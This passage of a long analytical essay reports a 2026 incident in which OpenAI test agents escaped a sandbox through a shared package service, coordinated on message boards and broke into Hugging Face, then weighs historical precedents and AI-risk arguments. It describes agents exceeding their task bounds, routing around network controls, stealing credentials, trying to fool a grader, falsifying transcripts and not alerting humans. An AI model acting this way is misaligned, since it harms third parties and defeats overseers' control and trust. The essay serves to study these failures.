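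| Everitt and colleagues | Eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested in March and April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the newest, scored highest |
| Hägele and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family | Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent |

Newer models therefore seem better at completing tasks and using their abilities, but their remaining failures may be just as erratic. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could complete a long simulated attack but sometimes got stuck repeating a failed action. An operator can't assume that a current agent will get stuck where a 2025 model did, or that it will get past that point just because it is more capable.

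## Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents left their assigned bounds

In July 2026, agents running on newer models than those in the laboratory studies got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. The incident was not a planned experiment on runaway agents, and the defenders at both companies were real. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's account, and a longer technical report gives the details. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both groups study AI safety.

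### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent from affecting anything outside. Many of these sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent worked on the problem for a long time, tried and failed to get online through the package service, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

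OpenAI had several chances to step in. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. The next day, staff followed a security alert to the test responsible and to the message board, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

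The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI revoked their credentials (passwords and access keys), blocked the route they had used to become administrators, and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

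### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days, and intended each to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking.

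By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had found a new way to leave messages. The main message board began that evening, when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes, and it later coordinated the work of hundreds of others.

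On 9 July, an agent broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal to look for a solution that an earlier agent might have left there. It found none, but the application became a base for later attacks. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

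Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) likens the incident to the Morris worm and quotes an account in which the agents reached only five Hugging Face customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

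At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, because their budgets were unlikely to have run out at the same time. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stoppage is very unlikely to have been a response to it.

### How the two companies responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real security signals from noise, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff closed the attacker's entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack took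 place over a weekend, and the company's list of later improvements includes a system that alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to work out what had happened. The agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

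When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI learned that they were its own only because they had returned to its network, where they gained full administrator access to a group of research machines. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI stopped the active test runs and then blocked the test. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

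Neither company could have contained the agents alone. Hugging Face could lock them out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop them from running, because they ran on its machines. For eleven days after the agents got back online, OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop them. Once it acted, the agents in the test could not continue, whereas nobody could have recalled a worm from thousands of strangers' computers. The delay came from failing to notice the agents or to take the early signs seriously enough.

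Hugging Face responded with familiar methods, such as patching software, issuing new credentials and rebuilding machines. These methods removed the intruders, but the incident is a weak test of them because most of the agents had already stopped running by the time the company locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Agents with unsolvable tasks

Most of the agents that found the message board had failed at what OpenAI had asked them to do. In all of OpenAI's previous attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

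(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

At least some of these tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with larger budgets were also more likely to join the board, so both failure and time to keep trying contributed.

The agents could clearly replan. Several of the flaws they exploited were unknown to the software's makers, so the agents can't simply have recalled them from training data. When the Morris worm could not enter some machines, it repeated the same attempts for twelve hours. An agent in the same position looked for solutions elsewhere, first on the package service and then on other companies' systems.

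Training may have encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and OpenAI's training process rewarded the agent for doing so. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed beyond the limits of their tasks more often as the run went on. The agents in July may have composed new plans, but training had already rewarded the general strategy of looking outside the task.

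Only a small minority of agents reached the message board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then 1,200 is at most 6% of them. Even fewer discovered anything important. One agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds then joined in. The formula for repeated attempts from the experiment by Guan and colleagues helps explain why a few discoveries were enough. If each of 1,200 agents had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way in, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

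1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The message board then made that one success available to all the agents. OpenAI had planned for agents working alone, and an estimate based on what a single agent could do would have been far too low for agents sharing their results.

### What happened after each block

OpenAI's repair of early July is the incident's best-known example of agents routing around a patch, but the agents met several other obstacles.

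| Date | Obstacle | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closed the known route and replaced the package service | New agents found another route by 8 July |
| 9 July | OpenAI's network controls refused one agent's attempt to reach the internet | The same agent found a way past the controls |
| 10 July | Hugging Face rejected some attempts to open accounts as the work of bots | Agents looked for workarounds |
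| 13 July | Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials and locked agents out | Some agents waited, and one reported that the route was dead |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the test runs | The agents in those runs stopped |

The repair did not last long. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages by 17:00 the next day. These were new runs, and the agent that started the main message board did not know about the earlier boards, so it can't have been reacting to their removal. In those 20 hours, agents built on the same model and facing the same kind of impossible task found different flaws in the same service. OpenAI also notes that the research model had been in training while agents had both a message board and internet access, so it may have learned in a general way that such routes existed.

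The result for OpenAI's security team was the same as if one agent had deliberately got around the repair, but the difference matters for the theory. An agent can defeat a patch without noticing it if the software has other flaws and enough agents are looking for them. Closing individual routes was unlikely to work for long while the agents could still reach the package service. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the test environment, so the agents could no longer reach any of its flaws.

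The 9 July case better fits the definition of routing around a patch, because a single agent was blocked and then found another way during the same run. However, the control was fixed, and nobody was watching and responding.

Hugging Face began shutting the agents out on 13 July. One of the remaining agents found that its access had expired, another thought an error message was due to maintenance or heavy traffic, and both decided to wait. This is some evidence that the agents were not good at getting around defenders. But the main coordinators were gone by then, and the few agents left may not have been typical of the 700 that had attacked.

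Agents could also build on the work of agents that had stopped running. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to clean out this shared storage as well as stop the agents.

### A mistaken model of the grader

The agents reasoned at length about the automatic grader that would score their work, which they saw as an opponent. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They would have passed if they had submitted those flags, because OpenAI's grader checked nothing else.

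The agents believed that a second check would reject any flag they obtained through a flaw other than the specified one. Their instructions said they would fail if they used another flaw, and the published paper on ExploitGym described a grader that enforced this rule. The agents inferred that the grader would read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and commands. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to fool this check or learn how it worked, but none of this improved their scores. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because of this check, and less to find answers.

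WannaCry also contained a wrong prediction about its opponents, which gave defenders a way to stop it. The agents' mistake instead kept many of them going, since they would have submitted their flags on 8 or 9 July and finished if they had understood the grader correctly. Even a wrong model of its defenders can evidently make an agent more dangerous, because the agent may go to great lengths to overcome a defence that doesn't exist.

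Unlike WannaCry, the agents could try to test their beliefs. Some arranged for information about the grader to reach the message board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader, but agents continued to believe there was a second check.

The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained results that an agent had faked, always as a small test. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. Both can be true if the graders and monitors used different records from those the investigators read, but neither account makes this clear.

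The agents often thought about automatic security checks at both companies, usually when a check blocked their next step, but they thought much less about human defenders. A few gave malicious uploads innocent-sounding descriptions. One considered keeping a method off the message board until it had finished, partly so that nobody would fix the flaw, which comes close to the last row of the graded scale. Wijk and colleagues found that such cases were rare and fairly weak, but they warn that their searches could have missed stronger ones.

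### Whether the agents were seeking power

The agents stole credentials, kept extending their access and set up accounts for themselves. On 20 July alone, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A security team that saw only these actions could easily have concluded that the agents were seeking power.

Their reasoning suggests that most sought the access for their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

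The main coordinator also behaved as though access to Hugging Face was only a means. It hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into, and assigned other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This was not, however, a controlled test like the one Kenton and colleagues propose.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to crash their runs or make them fail, because the results would help the other agents. Agents intent on keeping themselves running would not have agreed to this.

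Yet the group did accumulate a kind of power. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the collective. This did not require any agent to value control for its own sake. The incident began with agents recklessly pursuing a test score, and by 12 July hundreds of agents had a store of stolen credentials that few of them needed for anything specific.

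### Refusals and disorder

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that decided it was allowed. One agent identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. OpenAI quotes others that reached similar conclusions. In another case, an agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

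Some agents objected, but this rarely changed what happened. On the day the attack grew, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. One acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

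The older case reports did not show whether a program that understands a limit will respect it. In this incident, the agents understood the limits, and most ignored them. But they were responding to instructions given at the start and to their own sense of what was acceptable. Neither account describes anyone at OpenAI telling the agents to stop while they were running, so it gives no evidence about how they would have reacted to a direct correction.

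The agents were also disorganised. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent invited objections to a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a third and set off an action nobody wanted, so some agents started signing their messages. The agents confidently but wrongly predicted when their test machines would restart. Several appear to have disabled themselves in experiments.

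This disorder partly fits the "industrial accidents" that Hägele and colleagues predict. The agents' individual actions were often erratic, but for days they worked towards the same wrong goal of fooling the grader. Hägele and colleagues had allowed for such consistency when training rewards the wrong thing, as OpenAI's training did when it rewarded cheating.

### Other incidents in July

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested agents that already had internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get out of a sandbox to reach the internet. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute had also switched off the filters against misuse. The institute ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people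 or organisations on the internet.

The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, says that the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. As at OpenAI, the agents were much harder to notice than to stop. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, but the institute contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

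Because the institute reported how many runs ended without an incident, these figures show that unauthorised action was far from universal, even with internet access and no misuse filters. They also suggest large differences between models, although the number of actions alone doesn't give a rate for each model.

Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models in July and later found a fourth. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Since Anthropic's test environments were not sealed off, its incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of an ability to escape containment. They also make it harder to blame the events of July on one company's training methods.

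### Unusual conditions and a short investigation

All these agents were working on hacking tasks, which give an agent a reason and the skills to break into computers. The developers and testers had also removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later tested how often its models would attack outside systems during ExploitGym, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The July incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would behave this way. They are better evidence about security tests, where testers routinely remove safeguards.

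OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight before making the comparison, and a future incident might look different.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, which excluded the origins of the behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. It removed some details of how the research model was trained, which might have helped explain why that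 model was so persistent. The investigators say they noted in the text any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

They also could not run the research model themselves. There was too much material for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search about 1,300 transcripts. It made mistakes that they sometimes caught late, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

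On their first two visits, they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. They had more data by the third visit, when they discovered that agents had been falsifying results. The inquiry's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should address that question, as well as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

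## How AI risk writers and their critics have used the precedents

People were arguing about whether a machine's program limits the danger it poses long before the events of July 2026. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel debated it in *Science* in 1960, and later writers have returned to it with new examples.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960) made an early version of the disanalogy argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He argued that older machines had supplied only power, while newer ones also did some thinking and communicating, so "we cannot transfer to these new devices the assumptions which seemed axiomatic" a generation before.

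Wiener's main evidence came from draughts. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and always chose the move with the highest total. Opponents found them rigid. Between games, a learning program also worked out which weights went with winning in the games on record, so a trick that had once beaten it might not work again. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. He admitted that the list of factors might stay fixed, so that a program could give more weight to mobility but not add a factor that nobody had listed.

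Samuel himself wrote the best-known program of this kind. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will". He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary" ones that follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel could accept that his program beat him, since he had written its learning rule. But Wiener worried that people might not understand a machine's behaviour in time to interfere, and knowing the learning rule doesn't guarantee that they will. A reckless agent also does its damage through subsidiary intentions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and no programmer had written a rule that led from the test to the attack. Samuel's reply fits a program whose author wrote out its rules much better than it fits one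 that acquired its behaviour in training.

Wiener also argued that stopping a machine takes information as well as an off switch, even if the machine can't learn. He compared operators to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they can't sense their body's position. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late that they should turn it off. He illustrated this with two examples that don't adapt: the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which nearly drowns him by fetching water, and a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock. Slammer and Knight Capital support this argument about speed but not his claims about learning machines. In July 2026 OpenAI also had an off switch but lacked the information to use it.

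AI risk writers later claimed Wiener as a forerunner. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a "strong overlap" with the forum's discussions and quotes his passages on the broom and on war games. In the war-game passage, a military machine learns from simulated battles whose scoring rules do not match what the country wants, and finds a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival. This machine is a closer precedent than the broom for agents that spent days trying to fool a grader, because it finds the harmful policy itself.

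Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He explained that Wiener had been complacent then partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains, and that Wiener could not have foreseen how fast and complex they would become. Samuel then called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. But his own explanation of Wiener's complacency showed how a reassurance based on the limits of current machines can go out of date. Few computers in 1981 learned from experience, so their good record could not establish what learning machines would do.

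### The Flash Crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a newer case, the fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Prices had already dropped 4% that day when a mutual fund company started a program to sell a large number of futures contracts (agreements to trade at a set price on a later date). The program sold faster when trading was busier, because high volume normally means there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster and prices kept falling. About a trillion dollars in market value briefly disappeared, and some shares sold for one cent.

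A simplified model shows how a sensible rule can turn dangerous without changing. Suppose the fund sells a fraction f of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells changes hands m times in the next minute. If all other trading adds a constant volume B, then

V(next) = B + f × m × V(now)

According to American regulators, the fund's program aimed for 9% of the volume. If each contract changes hands five times, total volume settles at about 1.8 times B. At ten times, it settles at 10 times B. At twelve times, f × m is 1.08, which is greater than 1, so the volume grows without limit. The fund follows the same rule in all three cases, and only the other programs' behaviour differs.

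Bostrom drew three lessons from the crash. First, simple programs can interact in unexpected ways. Second, a program can keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, however much the results horrify people. Third, automation helped end the crash as well as cause it. An automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices steadied and soon recovered most of their losses. He concluded that some safety measures have to be in place beforehand and work without a human decision.

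He limited the comparison, calling the story a digression and the threat "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This caution was reasonable because the circuit breaker worked on programs that had no plan for getting around it, whereas a trading agent that could replan might send its orders to another market.

At least one retelling left out Bostrom's caveat that the threats differ in kind. In *Superintelligence*, an online review of Bostrom's book, Grossi (2016) grants that the trading programs were not especially intelligent, but advises readers to replace the Terminator with the Flash Crash as their metaphor for the dangers of AI. His list of lessons also omits the automatic safeguard, although the passage he quotes from the book describes it. This is only one reader's review, but it shows how easily readers can treat an illustration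 as the main evidence.

A passage in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) makes the opposite argument, citing flash crashes to show that a machine "doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage". It treats mediocre software with too much authority as the more immediate concern. Its account of what happened on the market matches Bostrom's, and the disagreement is over whether the main danger is what future machines will be able to do or what people already let simple ones control.

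### Rockets, reactors and a missing hyphen

Other writers compare AI to disasters in which no program ran out of control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors describe several in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and a 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory that killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that reactors still have accidents even though engineers understand them well and test their parts to extremes. They conclude that AI developers, who understand their systems far less, should expect accidents too.

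This reasoning depends on what people know about a machine, not on whether it can adapt. The same work also includes an example from AI. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write uplifting text when somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. Training then pushed the model towards hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. Like Power Peg, the training program did what its code specified and had no way to detect that the result was absurd.

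Writers who use disasters as brief illustrations tend to lose details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, attributes the Challenger explosion to a missing O-ring seal. The seal was in place, but cold weather had stiffened it, and engineers had warned against the launch the night before. Calling the seal missing suggests an assembly oversight and leaves out the ignored warning, which suggests a failure of management. The survey also mentions the Mariner 1 spacecraft "crashing due to a single missing hyphen". When that rocket went off course in 1962, a safety officer deliberately destroyed it about five minutes after launch, so the case is an example of successful containment as well as fragile software.

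The survey classes harm as an accident when people or AI systems don't realise what their decisions will lead to, and as misalignment when an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. Under these definitions their conduct was misalignment, even though most of them were not seeking power. Challenger and Mariner 1 would then be precedents for a different kind of harm.

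In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare building superintelligence to launching space probes, running reactors and securing computers. Engineers can't retrieve a probe to repair it, and a chain reaction can escalate faster than a reactor's operators can respond. Computer security is the only one of the three with an intelligent opponent searching for flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, and that a failure after that would leave nobody to learn from it. Past disasters illustrate why succeeding on the first attempt would be hard, but people survived them and built better probes and reactors. The claim that there will be no second attempt therefore needs separate support. That claim also concerns an AI that can overpower its developers. OpenAI had several chances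 with agents that were merely reckless, and it used some of them badly.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, avoid the question of adaptivity by comparing organisations instead of machines. They study Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argue that AI developers face the same pressures "regardless of how capable AI systems become". Normalisation of deviance means that people gradually accept warning signs because nothing terrible has followed yet. They conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still produce a catastrophe. Their comparison fits the weeks before the July attack, when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the runs continue. But it can't show how much harder an adaptive agent would be to stop once the organisation had failed.

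### Normal accidents

The Foundation for American Innovation commentary that compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm calls the attack "a normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow coined this term in a 1984 book written partly in response to Three Mile Island. He used "normal" to mean inevitable, not ordinary or harmless. Perrow argued that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident if its parts interact in complex ways that nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that there is no time to step in.

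At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. Neither the tag nor the valve was dangerous by itself. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that in a normal accident, unlike the failure of a single component, the operators can't understand the events that lead to it. Complex interactions call for people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation can't fully provide both.

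*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow contrasted normal accidents with Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl, which he blamed on serious failures of management. Two of these disasters are among the main examples in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which also cites Perrow for the view that accidents are inevitable. The distinction affects what people should do, because better managers could have prevented the Challenger disaster. With a normal accident, they could only limit the damage or decide not to build the system.

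The Hugging Face attack fits Perrow's theory well on unexpected interactions but poorly on tight coupling. Nobody at OpenAI expected agents to use a software package service as a message board, or a mistaken belief about a grader to lead hundreds of them to attack another company's servers. But OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages about six weeks before the attack, and a tightly coupled system doesn't give its operators that long to react. By Perrow's standard, the incident seems to resemble Challenger at least as much as it does Three Mile Island.

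The components in Perrow's theory, such as valves, also don't look for new ways to affect the rest of the plant. OpenAI's agents tested the package service until they found connections its designers had missed, and told each other about them. Unlikely interactions between components become much more likely when the components search for them, so the theory may underestimate how often such systems will fail.

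The commentary is mainly about what institutions learn from failure. It argues that "we cannot make progress without making mistakes along the way", and describes the years of work that followed the Morris worm. The first emergency response team began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no team to call. The commentary cites the historians Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who argue that the main difficulty was trust between strangers, not technology. These lessons apply whether or not the intruder can adapt. The advice to welcome such incidents is less reliable, because it assumes that each one will be small enough to recover from.

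Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" dispute that accidents are inevitable. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people have run complex, hazardous systems for long periods without catastrophe. Hendrycks and his co-authors use both traditions. They recommend a strong safety culture to make accidents rarer, and want developers to keep the remaining ones from becoming catastrophes.

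### Ordinary safeguards

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in this direction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect control to stay "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They favor methods already familiar from other software, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving a program access only to what it needs, rather than requiring a person to approve every action. They consider that requirement an extreme form of oversight, because the person either ends up approving actions without scrutiny or loses business to a less careful competitor.

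Their confidence rests partly on how companies adopt technology, not on any claim that AI has a fixed repertoire. A business that finds a system unreliable in small tasks has good reason not to trust it with large ones. This partly answers the worry about machines that follow instructions too literally, because the makers of a program that misreads simple requests will usually find out early. The argument is weaker for agents that are reliable at most tasks and reckless only when a task turns out to be impossible.

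The events of July support the two researchers on one important point, because OpenAI's eventual removal of the package service was an ordinary safeguard. But OpenAI had such safeguards available all along, and people stay in control as the essay describes only if companies use them.

Critics dispute the claim that AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with six theses in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the inference that AI belongs with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. That objection is sound as far as it goes, because a technology can arrive slowly and still be unlike any before it. But the case for ordinary safeguards can hold without calling AI normal, since whether cutting a network connection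 works depends on technical facts. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it.

### Misbehaviour or a warning shot

Writers who played down the Hugging Face incident argued that the agents were taking a hacking test without their usual safeguards, that OpenAI may have set up the test environment badly, and that AI models had been cheating on tests for years. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concedes all of this but rejects attempts to play down what it sees as a misaligned AI going rogue. It also grants that the AI was, in some sense, only doing what OpenAI told it to do, and responds, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" It compares the AI to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that converts the whole world into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as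 possible.

The reply refutes the claim that obeying an instruction makes an agent safe, but it doesn't show that the agents resembled the paperclip maximiser in other ways. The imaginary maximiser defeats everyone who tries to stop it, whereas OpenAI's agents stopped when the company ended their runs. The post leaves open whether the AI would have fought being turned off if that had threatened its score. It also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has left its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control. This is close to the distinction between reckless and power-seeking agents, but it depends on where the agent is running as well as on its goals.

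One premise of the post, which appeared before the August investigation, was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key. The investigators concluded instead that the agents did so mainly to learn how to fool the grader.

Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, speaking for herself and not for METR, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but found more than a thousand working together, some of which gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Later models might then join and conceal it until the company had handed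 over so much of its work that it no longer controlled its own systems.

Cotra compares recent AI agents with slightly older ones instead of with the Morris worm. This avoids the gap between fixed programs and adaptive agents, but it extrapolates from a single large jump. The steps she counts, such as greater scale, cooperation and deception, have no common unit, so "halfway" is a personal judgement. She acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, but she is concerned that they could have done so if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a grader.

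Soares more dramatically called the affair "GPT's first felony", according to the Foundation for American Innovation commentary. Sceptics and alarmed observers can agree on most of the facts. They differ over whether the next group of agents will have the same aims with better skills, or will also aim to stay out of human control.

### Two inferences from the same cases

Two inferences recur in these debates, though careful writers qualify both. The escape inference is that even simple programs got out of control, so more capable ones will too. The containment inference is that people contained the old programs, so they will contain the new ones. The same outbreak can support either inference, depending on where the account ends. The Morris worm was out of control on its first night, but people were bringing it under control by the following evening.

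Greater ability sometimes adds to the danger, since an agent can find a way out that no worm's author had listed. The escape inference assumes that it always does. But Power Peg and MCAS did so much damage partly because they were too simple to be corrected, so these cases don't show that danger rises with ability. The inference also leaves out the vast number of simple programs that never got out of control. The cases do show that a program can cause serious harm without intelligence or a wish for power, and the passage in OODA Loop claims little more than that.

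The containment inference assumes that the measures that worked before did not depend on the program's behavior staying fixed. But creating a directory named "sh" and moving the White House website to a new address each worked because the worm involved could not change its approach. Pulling out a cable does not depend on this, provided the agent has not already copied itself elsewhere. Anyone who relies on the inference therefore has to specify which measure they mean. They also have to define success, since people usually contained the old programs after the worst of the damage.

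Adaptivity can affect escape and containment in opposite directions. Let p be the chance that a system gets out of control and q the chance that people then stop it before it does serious harm. The chance of serious harm is

H = p × (1 − q)

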